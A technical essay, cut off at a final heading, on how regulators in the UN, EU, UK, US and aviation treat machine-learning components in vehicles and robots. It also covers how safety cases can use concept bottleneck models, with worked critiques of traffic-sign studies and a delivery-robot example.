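Authorities can monitor vehicles on the road without looking inside their networks. In October 2026 the European Commission presented research to the drafting group on safety performance indicators, measurements that track how safely a fleet drives. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the working papers of WP.29 and its groups, reports that the researchers used a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to test how well simple measurements separate crashes from normal driving. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and the time left before a collision at current speeds scored 0.832.

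Indicators based on a car's outward behavior, such as sudden braking or close approaches, already work fairly well, so a concept layer would have to add to them. It might do so when a car fails to register a pedestrian and avoids hitting them only by luck, without braking suddenly or coming close. If the car also keeps its raw sensor data, an engineer can find the failure by comparing that data with the concept values.

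WP.29 is also preparing a guidance and interpretation document for both instruments. The May 2026 version, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), covers the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulations and the thresholds for reporting incidents, and adds no obligations. WP.29 may adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). A UK paper of September 2026 found that Regulation 185 has some requirements without assessment provisions and some assessment provisions that match no requirement. Until WP.29 resolves these mismatches, two authorities could reasonably ask for different evidence for the same vehicle.

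A supplier can make the evidence harder to obtain. The UK and its vehicle approval agency have examined whether an authority could approve a driving system separately from the car, as authorities already do with tyres and lamps. They list withheld information as a possible problem. A car manufacturer that bought such a system might be able to read its concept values without seeing the supplier's records of how they were trained and tested.

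### The dispute over artificial intelligence

Siddartha Khastgir, who leads safe autonomy research at Warwick, calls the new global rules for automated vehicles "technology neutral" (University of Warwick, *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN*, 2026). A single network that turns camera images into steering commands must meet the same performance requirements as a classic system with separate modules. This approach followed several years of disagreement about whether AI needed its own rules.

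Russia argued in 2021 that AI is software, and therefore a design feature for which regulators should not write design requirements (*Artificial intelligence definition and specifics of its application for automated road vehicles*, 2021). At a meeting in September 2022, France described transparency as the basis for trust in AI and stressed the importance of being able to check that AI systems work properly, while the United States questioned the need to regulate AI at all (UNECE, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022).

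In May 2023, OICA, which represents vehicle manufacturers, presented *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023), written with the European suppliers' association CLEPA. The paper held that existing regulations were still effective for machine learning as manufacturers then used it. France welcomed the principle that developers should validate software and then freeze it, but noted that the technology's behaviour is not always repeatable. The UK wanted regulators to consider the specific difficulty of testing learned systems. The European Commission reported trouble evaluating the technology in terms of "expandability", presumably a misprint for "explainability" in the meeting report.

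Industry's argument is strongest for behaviour that a test can measure. If a braking system must stop a car within a given distance, the authority can measure that distance whether a programmer or a training process produced the software. The argument is weaker where a regulation requires the authority to examine how the manufacturer made the system safe. DfT's *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024), from the UK transport ministry, noted that several UN regulations require a functional safety assessment, but UNECE had no framework for assessing AI inside a safety-critical system. In March 2025 the UK and Germany proposed a dedicated group on AI because approval authorities and their technical services lacked a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop it (UNECE's *AI* (2025)).

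WP.29 adopted a first document on AI in vehicles, UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024). It recommends that manufacturers validate AI systems before deployment and that no software update significantly change a certified function without renewed certification. Members disagreed about the document's status. It began as a draft resolution and became a guidance document, and Canada and the European Commission saw no need to endorse it at that stage.

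The AI group is writing a reference document, due to go to WP.29 in June 2027. Its April 2026 catalogue lists 23 risks, including "blackbox behaviour", according to GlobalAutoRegs. For each risk, the group lists standards that may help, including ISO/PAS 8800. In June, OICA and CLEPA asked the group to cut the table of risk management practices down to the names of standards, while France supported keeping the secretariat's text on how to mitigate black-box behaviour. The choice matters to an assessor because the annex on explainability in ISO/PAS 8800 is optional, so a reference to the standard alone would require very little.

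On 19 December 2025, a month before the working party approved the draft automated driving rules, the associations CLEPA and OICA submitted *ADS* (2025), a paper clarifying a statement on the use of artificial intelligence in connection with the draft GTR. The finished rules did not settle the hardest case, end-to-end systems. In October 2026 Japan asked the drafting group to consider these systems, citing limited visibility into how the model decides, difficulty in reproducing its behaviour, and difficulty in finding the root cause of an accident. Japan's paper proposes that the group first identify the issues, then discuss possible requirements specific to end-to-end systems, and only then amend the rules.

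A strict concept layer would meet these concerns only for the part of the decision from concepts to command. An investigator could reproduce that part exactly by rerunning the decision head on the logged concept values.

Any amendment is some way off, since the group that will continue the work first meets in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026 and GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2029 as the latest date for its final proposals. The group's mandate requires the proposals to be performance based and technology neutral, so they seem unlikely to require a concept layer in every car. Requiring manufacturers to be able to reconstruct a decision after an accident would fit the mandate better.

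Members also disagree about retraining. A recent paper on AI in the UN forum, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained model as a new version that needs new validation, verification and assessment. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system that would control the manufacturer's processes and remove the need to reapprove each model update. The stricter approach is safer for a concept layer because retraining can change what a concept responds to without changing its label, so old test results may no longer apply.

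### National rules for cars

The EU already had rules for fully automated vehicles. The European Commission justified them on the grounds that the systems were too complex to assess by performance tests alone, so manufacturers also had to supply documents. A commented draft from the European Commission (2021) would have required an outline of the software architecture and an account of the "means by which the realization of ADS logic is determined", where ADS stands for automated driving system. An ordinary design document could have met this requirement. A diagram of a concept bottleneck would also be a good answer, as long as it showed any side channels.

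China took part in the UN work and published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. China's representative had earlier told the working party that the national rules built on the draft GTR and added more detailed provisions. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the Secretary of State for Transport authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The government must publish a statement of safety principles for these decisions, which must aim for safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company responsible for how it drives. The government plans to bring the whole scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

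The Act has no separate test for machine learning and does not require interpretability. Under the Act, a company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information, or withholds such information when it has a duty to provide it. A company that describes a concept layer to the authorities by writing "the car brakes only when it detects a hazard" therefore needs test results to support the word "only". The Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce future risks, without assigning blame. They could use a record of concept values to decide where to look first.

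In the United States, a manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve the design before sale, but it can investigate defects and order recalls. Inside Global Tech noted in May 2026 that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force. A manufacturer may therefore write a safety case for its own use, for a state permit or for the public, but no federal official has to accept it before the car goes on sale.

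In January 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on the draft GTR, including its technical merit, compatibility with US standards, effects on innovation, and supporting data. It did not ask specifically about machine learning. In its comment, AAMVA (2026), the association of state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, supported the draft's preference for performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones.

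In July 2026 NHTSA also began updating its voluntary guidance. The possible chapters include one on safety cases and one on verification and validation, but none on interpretability. The agency plans to accept comments until 31 July 2027, so developers who want US guidance on learned components can still propose it.

### Machinery and the EU AI Act

The delivery robot travels on pavements at walking pace, so rules for road vehicles are a poor fit. In the EU it would probably count as machinery. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and has separate provisions for some uses of machine learning.

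Manufacturers can assess most machinery themselves, but a notified body must assess safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A notified body is an independent organisation designated by a member state. The same rule applies when the manufacturer builds such systems into a machine.

The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a detector that continues to learn after sale, but lawyers can dispute whether it covers a network whose weights the developer froze before sale. A cautious developer would ask a notified body early on. Rewriting the delivery robot's decision head as ordinary code would not resolve the question, because the learned predictor would still determine whether the robot stops for a person.

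Under Annex III of the regulation, machines that have self-evolving behaviour and operate with some autonomy must record data on their safety-related decisions and keep it for a year, so that the manufacturer can demonstrate conformity if an authority asks. Such a record could include four yes/no values per frame, which would take up only about 53 megabytes a year at ten frames a second for eight hours a day, before any time stamps. But if "person in path" was wrongly set to "no", the authority could not tell from the values alone whether a person had been there.

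The annex also requires something close to an explanation. Where relevant, such a machine must communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way, including "what it is going to do and why". This is an ergonomics requirement, meant to help people work near the machine. A display reading "stopping: person in path" might meet it, but would be weak evidence in a safety case until the developer had shown that the "person in path" concept caused the stop.

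The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, imposes a more general duty. Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk AI systems transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Other articles require automatic logs and human oversight. The Act does not prescribe an explanation method. Good instructions about accuracy and known limitations may help a deployer more than seeing the network's internal values.

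An AI system can count as high-risk when it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment under certain EU laws. As adopted in 2024, the Act includes machinery among these products, so the delivery robot's detector could fall under both regulations. The adopted text applies the duties for these products from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of wider amendments. A developer should check the current consolidated text for the date and the treatment of machinery.

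Article 13 does not apply directly to road vehicles and aircraft, but the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new technical rules under vehicle and aviation law. Car suppliers have wanted to keep this separation. CLEPA's *Driving AI adoption in automotive* (2025) called for a clear distinction between general AI rules and sector-specific rules, and warned against overlapping monitoring requirements. The Commission could still introduce an interpretability requirement for cars through vehicle law, in whatever form it chose.

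### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft designs, has gone further than the road regulators in specifying what it wants to know about a learned component. Its non-binding concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) sets out what EASA expects of applicants until formal rules exist.

Much of the paper concerns learning assurance, a planned process for showing that the developer has found and corrected errors in training and that the model generalises well enough to unseen inputs. The applicant has to define the conditions of use, manage the training and test data, verify the trained model, and then verify it again on the hardware that will run it. AMLAS calls for similar evidence, and an applicant could take each concept through EASA's process in the same way.

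EASA treats explainability separately and divides it by audience. Engineers, certification staff and accident investigators need explanations during development and after operation. The applicant should identify what information each group needs, document the methods that provide it, and record the data needed to analyse an incident. Pilots and other end users need explanations while the system is running, and these should be clear, relevant, appropriately detailed and timely.

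Many claims about concept layers overlook the difference between what engineers and pilots need. An engineer may want every concept value for every frame, with its uncertainty, while a pilot with four seconds to react may need one word. A layer that serves the engineer well can distract the pilot, so an applicant has to test the display with the people who will use it. Approval from either group doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful to what the model computed.

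The paper covers systems that assist a person (Level 1) or work in a team with one (Level 2), but not the more autonomous systems of Level 3. EASA's most detailed objectives for explanation therefore apply to systems where a person is present to read the explanations and act on them. A drone that flies without such a person falls outside the guidance, though its developer would still find the objectives for engineers and investigators useful.

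In November 2025 EASA began to turn this work into formal rules by publishing a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It was open for comment until February 2026. The proposal also responds to the AI Act, whose requirements apply to aviation only through aviation law.

EASA has been expecting a supporting industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, from the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE International. It is a process standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain machine learning, and its first edition covers only models trained before use. The two bodies had not published it when EASA released its proposal. Until EASA accepts a finished standard, applicants have to agree on their methods with the agency project by project.

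### Evidence demanded and possible uses of a concept layer

| Regime and who decides | Evidence demanded | Duty to explain decisions | Possible use of a concept layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 185: type approval authority | Audited safety management system, safety case, tests, in-service monitoring | No specific duty for AI; Japan has raised the issue for end-to-end systems | Divide a claim into detection and reaction; check on the track whether the stated reason was present |
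| UN GTR 26: each country chooses | The same, once a country puts it into national law | The same | The same |
| Great Britain, Automated Vehicles Act: Secretary of State | Evidence that the vehicle drives safely and legally | None specific to AI, but false safety information can be a crime | Support claims about why the vehicle acts; help inspectors after an incident |
| United States: manufacturer, with NHTSA able to order recalls | Certification to existing federal standards; guidance on safety cases is voluntary | None | Internal safety case; defect investigations |
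| EU Machinery Regulation: notified body for self-evolving safety components | Technical file, third-party assessment, records of safety-related decisions | Some machines must tell operators what they will do and why | Part of the decision record; source for an operator display |
| EU AI Act: assessment under the product's own law | Risk management, data governance, logs, technical documentation | Deployers must be able to interpret the output | Help deployers understand a stop or a failure to stop |
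| EASA guidance: EASA | Learning assurance, safety assessment, human factors evidence | Separate objectives for engineers or investigators and for end users | Requirements for each concept; explanations suited to each audience |

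## Building the argument around a concept layer

None of these authorities prescribes the wording of the safety argument, so a developer who cites a concept layer must decide what to claim about it. "The robot is interpretable" is too vague for an assessor to accept or reject. To make a usable claim, the developer has to state who reads what, when they read it, and which safety claim becomes more credible as a result.

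### Claiming that a system is interpretable enough

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, provide a reusable GSN pattern for this part of a safety case. Its top goal is that the model is sufficiently interpretable in the intended context, and the developer specifies the model, the kind of interpretability and the context. The developer then argues that the method, context and format are right. The method is right if it gives the kind of explanation required by the claim and the explanation is faithful, meaning it describes what caused the output. The context is right if the explanation reaches the right audience at the right time, in the setting where they need it. The format is right if that audience can understand it.

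Suppose the delivery robot's developer wants accident investigators to be able to tell whether the concept predictor or the decision head failed. The method is to log the four concept values and the command, and the format is a table with one row per frame. The investigators need to read the log in their own office after a collision. If only the developer's engineers can open it, the claim fails because the setting is wrong, even if the log is accurate.

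Ward and Habli warn developers against testing only whether users find an explanation satisfying. An explanation built after training can closely imitate a model's outputs and still mislead people. It may not capture causes, several different explanations may fit the same model, and a tiny change in the input may produce a different explanation. Developers can avoid relying on an imitation by reading a value that the system computes on the way to its output.

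Their example is a DeepMind system that reads three-dimensional scans of the retina. *Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes two networks in sequence. The first turns the scan into maps that label each tissue, and the second uses these maps to produce a diagnosis and a referral. The paper gives a practical reason for the split: the maps do not depend on the type of scanner, so the diagnostic network only has to deal with differences between diseases.

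Ward and Habli fill in their pattern with retinal clinicians as the audience, the clinic as the setting, and a tissue map alongside every diagnosis. The clinicians can follow the system because, like them, it identifies tissues before it diagnoses. Ward and Habli call this transparency "by definition faithful" because the interpretation of the system's logic is that logic itself.

This premise is correct about the order of computation, since the diagnostic network works from the maps. From this order alone, a clinician cannot tell which part of a map led to the diagnosis, or whether the first network had a sound basis for its tissue labels. Ward and Habli acknowledge that both networks remain uninterpreted. The system also passes several alternative maps of the same scan to the diagnostic network, so a clinician who looks at one map sees only part of what the diagnosis depends on.

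A safety-case author can still use the premise if it is worded narrowly. For the delivery robot, "the head computes the command from the four concept values" is true by construction, and a code review can confirm it. "The robot stopped because a person was in its path" is a stronger claim, because it also depends on why the concept predictor output "yes".

### Putting named concepts into a network

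Schwalbe and Schels (2020), in *Concept Enforcement and Modularization as Methods for the ISO 26262 Safety Argumentation*, started from an ordinary trained network with no readable stage. They worked at Continental, a car parts supplier, and considered the methods in ISO 26262 insufficient for finding systematic faults in neural networks. Like other templates, their GSN template requires good results on a representative test set and robustness to small changes in the input. It adds a goal that the network uses the correct concepts and relations, supported by two further goals that the network uses the concepts essential for the task and applies sensible reasoning to them.

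To find a concept, they use the output of one layer, which for each image is a list of numbers z. They train a simple classifier that answers "yes" when w · z exceeds a threshold, where w is a list of learned weights. If the classifier works well, w marks the direction in which the layer represents the concept. They propose two uses for such directions:

- Concept enforcement. The developer selects concepts, writes rules about them, such as "a head usually belongs to a pedestrian", checks the rules with a mathematical solver, and retrains the network if it breaks them.
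- Modularisation. The developer removes weak connections, cuts the network where its values are readable, retrains the pieces if necessary, and assesses each piece separately.

Splitting the learned system into modules could give the safety argument the division it lacks. If only concept values pass from the earlier module to the later one, the later module has to work from them, as in a concept bottleneck.

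Schwalbe and Schels tested only the search for concepts, not the enforcement or the cutting. They took a traffic-sign classifier with 98.2% accuracy on 15 kinds of sign and searched one of its layers for the digits on speed-limit signs. They measured the overlap between the area their detector marked and the area the digit covered, where 1 is a perfect match. For the digit 3, their best set-up averaged 0.473 over ten runs. Without a preliminary round of training for the detector, it scored 0.094. These figures are weak for safety evidence, though some of the shortfall may come from scaling up a coarse grid.

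Even a perfect overlap would not satisfy their goal that the network *uses* essential concepts, because a feature can be readable without influencing the output. An author with only this evidence should write "represents" in the goal instead of "uses".

In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each concept and then combined the outputs to name a traffic sign. They used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public set of photographs of 43 kinds of sign, and described the signs with 43 concepts for colours, shapes, numbers and symbols. Each kind of sign has a code, its list of "yes" and "no" values for the concepts.

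Before training anything, the team found that the concept codes for Yield and most warning signs differed in only one value. Both codes described a white triangle with a red border, and the warning signs' code added a symbol, so a model that missed the symbol would classify a warning sign as Yield. The codes left out that the Yield triangle points downwards. The team replaced "triangular" with separate concepts for upward and downward triangles, which raised the difference to three values. When they then flipped up to 5% of the concept values at random, the model recognised Yield signs much more reliably than before.

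This is one of the best arguments for a concept list. With an ordinary classifier, the same confusion would have shown up only after training, as mistakes. However, the simulated errors were independent, and a dirty or badly lit sign can cause errors in several concepts at once.

Separate networks also make repairs easier. The concept networks averaged 97.6% balanced accuracy, a measure that gives equal weight to images with and without the concept, but the worst reached only 83.3%. Heidemann and colleagues retrained four weak networks with photographs from African, Arabic and Belgian collections. Accuracy on whole signs rose only from 97.66% to 97.83%. The other 40 networks were unchanged, so their test records remained valid. That is more useful for a safety case than the small gain in accuracy, although the developer would still have to test the combined system again.

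### The semantic gap

Specifying only "recognise Roadwork signs" leaves a semantic gap, because the network has to infer from examples what a Roadwork sign is. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) traces such gaps to an unpredictable environment, a complex system, and the transfer of decisions from people who understand the context to a machine that doesn't. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) adds that researchers have not settled how much detail a description of the operating domain needs.

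Costa de Araujo and colleagues want to narrow this gap with a concept bottleneck, but they use "gap" in two senses. In their background section, it means the distance between intention and specification, while in their abstract it means the distance between the specified behaviour and the behaviour the network learned. Writing down that a Roadwork sign is white and triangular, with a red border and a construction symbol, immediately narrows the first distance, but it doesn't affect the second until somebody shows that the trained network responds to those features.

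For the overall argument, they adopt a structure by Burton and Herd. Its top goal, G1, is that the learned system satisfies its safety requirements within a defined context. The strategy is to show that the developers have identified functional insufficiencies and have minimised or mitigated them. Five goals support it, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues list contributions from the concept layer to four of them. (These labels belong to Burton and Herd's structure, so G2 and G3 here differ from the delivery robot's G2 and G3.)

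| Goal | What the developer must show | Contribution of the concept layer |
|---|---|---|
| G2 Specification | The requirements are complete enough to keep risk acceptably low | Concepts describe the inputs in more detail |
| G3 Data | The data are sufficient for training and for testing | None listed |
| G4 Design | The chosen design can meet the requirements | A readable middle layer, with rules on its values |
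| G5 Performance | Tests show that the model meets the requirements | Extra requirements for individual concepts |
| G6 Operation | The system detects and handles remaining insufficiencies | The same rules, applied while the system runs |

Burton and Herd, drawing on earlier work, also distinguish three places where such an argument can be weak. The context may be wrong, for example if the robot meets conditions that nobody assumed. The evidence may be unreliable, for example if people labelled the test images carelessly. Or the inference may fail, because the context and evidence are sound but do not establish the goal above them. The main problem with the traffic-sign argument is its inference.

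### A safety argument for Roadwork signs

The example is a driver-assistance function for motorways that asks the driver to take over when it recognises a Roadwork sign, so a missed sign is the dangerous error. Costa de Araujo and colleagues used the same German photographs and sorted their own 43 concepts into five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. There are also 43 kinds of sign, but the match is a coincidence. They used sequential training and yes/no concept values.

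The paper's top requirement is that the system detects Roadwork signs. For an ordinary network, this becomes a minimum recall (the share of real Roadwork signs that the model finds) and a minimum precision (the share of its Roadwork detections that are correct). The bottleneck allows four more requirements, one for each of the concepts "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site". On Roadwork signs, the recall of each concept must reach a threshold θ. The paper gives no value for θ, so a developer would have to derive one from the hazard.

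These requirements need two corrections before they are reused. The printed formulas define recall and precision over the same set of images, but recall should be computed over all real Roadwork signs and precision over all images the model classified as Roadwork. The concept requirements cover only recall, so a predictor that answered "construction site" for every image would fully satisfy the requirement for that concept. Developers should also test each concept on signs that lack it.

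The requirement for "construction site" also adds less than the other three. Only Roadwork signs carry that symbol, so the images labelled "construction site" are exactly the images labelled "Roadwork". Requiring high recall on the concept is almost the same as requiring high recall on the sign, which was already a requirement for the ordinary network.

For run-time checks, the team wrote five rules. The predictor must report exactly one main colour and one shape, at most one border colour, and at most three numbers and three symbols. If a prediction breaks a rule, the system can raise a flag. The team also proposed the Hamming distance as a measure of how badly the model has failed. This is the number of concept values that differ between the predicted code c and the correct code c′:

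h(c, c′) = Σᵢ |cᵢ − c′ᵢ|

The paper shows four images on which the predictor made mistakes.

| True sign | Model's answer | Mistakes in the concepts | Hamming distance | Rule broken? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadwork | Yield | Missed the construction symbol | 1 | No |
| End of 80 km/h limit | Correct | Added a red border | 1 | No |
| Priority road | No entry | Missed main colour, border colour and shape | 3 | Yes, two |
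| Beware of ice/snow | Keep right | Missed all four concepts and added three wrong ones | 7 | No |

The rules catch one of the three wrong answers, but not the missed Roadwork sign. Better rules on the same concepts would not catch it either, because when its symbol goes undetected, the sign has exactly the same code as a genuine Yield sign. Any rule that rejected it would also reject every correctly read Yield sign. With separate concepts for upward and downward triangles, the change Heidemann and colleagues made, a warning sign with no detected symbol would match no sign in the set, and a rule could flag it.

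The examples also show that Hamming distance is a poor measure of danger. The missed Roadwork sign is the one error that defeats the purpose of the function, yet it has the smallest distance an error can have. Because Hamming distance gives every concept the same weight, it finds images where the predictor got many concepts wrong, such as the blurred ice warning. This is useful for cleaning up a dataset, but to measure severity, a developer would have to weight each mistake by its consequences for the vehicle.

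### What readability cost

Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the bottleneck and an ordinary network 50 times each, from different random starting values. They calculated precision and recall for each kind of sign and averaged them.

| Measure | Bottleneck, average | Ordinary network, average | Bottleneck, best | Ordinary network, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.34% | 99.06% | 98.15% | 99.55% |
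| Precision | 96.70% | 98.66% | 97.42% | 99.25% |
| Recall | 95.72% | 98.63% | 97.56% | 99.29% |

The readable bottleneck model gets 2.66% of the images wrong, almost three times the ordinary network's 0.94%. The paper nevertheless describes the average drop in accuracy as relatively minor. On Roadwork signs alone, the bottleneck's recall was about two percentage points lower on average.

The best bottleneck from 50 runs missed only one Roadwork sign. The team concludes that fine-tuning could reduce the gap to a single error, but the experiment involved no fine-tuning. Because the best run was chosen by its results on the test images, some of its success may be luck. A developer who chooses a model this way needs a fresh set of images to measure its accuracy.

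The team suspects that yes/no concept values caused part of the loss. Heidemann and colleagues found some support for this. Their simplest way of combining the concepts was 96.01% accurate with yes/no values and 97.66% accurate with continuous scores, but a decision tree did slightly better with yes/no values. Continuous scores also allow leakage, so a developer cannot switch to them and keep the same argument.

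Readability would have to compensate for the extra errors, most plausibly by helping the system detect them. Whether it does depends on how many of the wrong answers break a rule, which the paper does not count.

### Recomputing the alignment table

Costa de Araujo and colleagues tested whether the model's answers agree with its concepts. They sorted the test images by whether the label was right and whether all 43 concepts were right. Images with even one wrong concept are in the right-hand column.

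| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

The four figures add up to 12,630 images. The label was right on 12,288 + 57 = 12,345 of them, or 97.74%. That accuracy matches neither the 97.34% average nor the best run's 98.15%, so the table must come from another run. A safety case should identify the exact model behind each result, because an assessor cannot combine a recall figure from one model with a table from another.

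The bottleneck gave 285 wrong labels, whereas the ordinary network would average about 119 on the same number of images. To make up for this lower accuracy, the bottleneck's rules would have to catch at least 166 of its 285 errors, or 58%. They would probably raise few needless alarms, because the team derived them from the correct codes, so only the 57 images with a right label and a wrong concept could trigger one. The comparison still favours the bottleneck, because it assumes the ordinary network has no run-time checks, though it could have them.

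The zero in the table comes from testing the decision head on at most 43 different inputs. The label was right in all 12,288 cases where all the concepts were right, but the head receives only yes/no values, and every correctly read Roadwork sign gives it the same code. It is good to know that the head gets all of these codes right, but an engineer could have established this by listing them, much as the delivery robot's developer can print sixteen rows.

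Of the 342 images with a concept error, 57, or one in six, still got the right label. The team finds these cases worrying because the stated reasons do not match the sign. This is a drawback for an investigator, because a log that records a red border where there was none is wrong even if the label was right. The correct labels also have a harmless explanation, which is that the head learned from the predictor's actual outputs, including its mistakes, and may have learned to correct common ones. A round sign with an 8, a 0 and diagonal stripes almost certainly marks the end of an 80 km/h limit, whatever the colour of its border.

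### Reading the concepts or recognising the sign

Costa de Araujo and colleagues call the agreement in this table internal coherence and treat it as evidence that the model predicts from the concepts in the specification. This is the weakest inference in the argument because of how they labelled the images.

The team assigned concepts to each kind of sign and gave every photograph of that kind the same list, without checking what was visible in each one. A Roadwork sign with snow over its symbol would therefore still be labelled "construction site: yes", and training would penalise a predictor for correctly reporting that no symbol was visible.

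Every training label has the form c = code(y), where y is the kind of sign and code(y) is its list of concepts. The concept labels therefore contain no more information about an individual photograph than the name of the sign does. The predictor can do well by detecting the colour, shape and symbol separately, as the safety argument assumes. It can also do well by recognising the whole sign, as an ordinary classifier does, and outputting the matching code.

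The alignment table cannot distinguish between these two possibilities. Suppose a network classified 12,345 of the 12,630 signs correctly and looked up the code for whichever sign it predicted. Its concepts would all be correct when the prediction was right, and would be those of the wrong sign otherwise, so its table would read 12,345, 0, 0 and 285. This network would appear more coherent than the real one without detecting any concepts.

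The ice warning that the model took for "Keep right" looks like this kind of failure. The predictor reported a blue, round sign with an arrow, which is a consistent description of a different sign, not a description of a white triangle with one or two mistakes. Other images are evidence against a pure look-up, which could not produce the empty description of the priority road sign or the extra red border. A weak or mixed impression of the whole sign might still produce such fragments, because each concept has its own threshold. Four images are too few to tell which explanation is right.

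Training does favor learning real concepts to some extent. Many signs are triangular, so detecting triangles is an efficient way to get many labels right. This advantage disappears for a symbol that occurs on only one kind of sign, such as the construction symbol, on which the whole safety function depends.

A concept model can confidently predict features that are missing from the image. Fraunhofer IKS's *Concept-based Models* describes a test in which researchers removed a bird's bill, or its whole head, from the picture, and the model still predicted the bill concepts with high confidence. Ordinary accuracy figures usually do not reveal this failure, because intact birds have bills. *SL-CBM* (2026) likewise reports that existing concept bottleneck models often fail to connect concepts with the relevant part of the image.

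Costa de Araujo and colleagues describe each reasoning step as traceable to the defined concepts, although they acknowledge that correlated concepts can hide what the model has learned and that the concept predictor is still a black box. Their evidence supports this claim for the step from concepts to label. To support it for the step from image to concepts, a developer would need photographs in which concepts that usually appear together do not, such as a warning triangle with its symbol covered. The foreign signs that Heidemann and colleagues added may help in training because they too can break the usual combinations, by showing a familiar symbol on an unfamiliar sign.

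### From a concept list to a safe robot

A concept layer can support claims of very different strength. The table lists four for the delivery robot, starting with the weakest.

| Claim | Wording for the delivery robot | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specification coverage | The concepts distinguish every situation in which the robot must act differently | Hazard analysis; review of the concept list |
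| Concept accuracy | "Person in path" is "yes" when a person is in the path, within a stated error rate | Tests on images that people labelled one by one |
| Traceable decisions | The robot stops because the predictor detected a person | Proof that the head has no other input; experiments on what changes each concept |
| Safe behaviour | The robot stops in time for people on these pavements | All of the above, plus evidence about timing, brakes and conditions of use |

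Specification coverage is a property of a document, so a developer can argue for it before training a network. Costa de Araujo and colleagues come close to it for traffic signs, because the law fixes sign designs and each has a short description. But their claim that concepts can "fully specify" images goes too far. A clean Roadwork sign at noon and a half-hidden one at night have the same code, so the list covers the design of the signs but not the conditions in which a camera records them. Costa de Araujo and colleagues also expect pedestrians to be much harder to describe. *What's in the Bottle*, a 2026 survey, treats the choice and definition of concepts as an open problem for the whole field.

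To move up to concept accuracy, the developer has to define each concept precisely enough for two people to label the same image the same way. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) gives the example requirement "detect a pedestrian in the road", which needs a definition of a pedestrian, a distance, a permitted degree of occlusion, and a limit on consecutive misclassifications. The developer then needs labels for individual images, a numerical threshold for each concept, and tests in the conditions where the robot will work.

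Sometimes a coarser concept is safer. Burton and Herd suggest requiring a pedestrian detector to detect all obstacles, human or not, because nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like. The delivery robot's developer could likewise replace "person in path" with "obstacle in path". The robot would then also stop for a fallen branch, and the argument would no longer depend on a definition of a person. However, an investigator would learn less from the log, and the robot might stop for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

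A concept predictor can be highly accurate for the wrong reason. If people in the test recordings nearly always appear beside parked cars, a predictor that has learned to respond to the cars could pass the accuracy test and still miss a person on an empty pavement. To show that decisions are traceable, the developer therefore needs experiments that change the person while keeping the surroundings fixed, and others that do the reverse. The developer must also rule out side channels and leakage. Traceable decisions can still be wrong, so the safety case must also show that the concepts are accurate.

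The step to safe behaviour is the largest, because it leaves the network and concerns what happens on the pavement. Burton writes the underlying promise as a contract:

for every input i: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here A stands for the assumptions about the environment and the rest of the system, M(i) is the learned system's output, and G is the guarantee that the output must satisfy. For the delivery robot, A would include daylight, the pavements of one town and working brakes, and G would require a timely stop command whenever a person is in the path. Developers cannot check every input, so the safety case has to rely on samples to show that the robot satisfies the contract often enough. This requires failure-rate calculations and an argument that the samples resemble real use.

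Concept accuracy is one of several quantities in this argument. At 6 km/h and ten frames a second, the robot travels about 17 centimetres between frames, so one missed detection may do no harm, while ten in a row leave it 1.7 metres less to brake in. A predictor with scattered errors could therefore be acceptable even if another with the same accuracy but long runs of errors is not. The range sensor may also stop the robot when the camera fails, and Burton counts an error as a safety failure only if later processing does not compensate for it.

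The assumptions in A also need evidence, but the concept values provide little because none of them records glare, rain or darkness. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a separate monitor that could help. It identifies the operating conditions suitable for a driving system's perception and gives human-readable explanations. The delivery robot's developer could use such a monitor to keep the robot off the pavement when low sun makes "person in path" unreliable.

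All this material still needs a connecting argument. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes that argument from the collected evidence and requires it to show how each documented result contributes to the absence of unreasonable risk. Filing the concept list, accuracy tables and log format in an appendix does not meet this requirement. The assessor should be able to start at the claim "the robot stops in time for people", follow the argument down to the test of one concept, and judge how much a wrong test result would weaken that claim.

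## Testing whether decisions depend only on the named concepts

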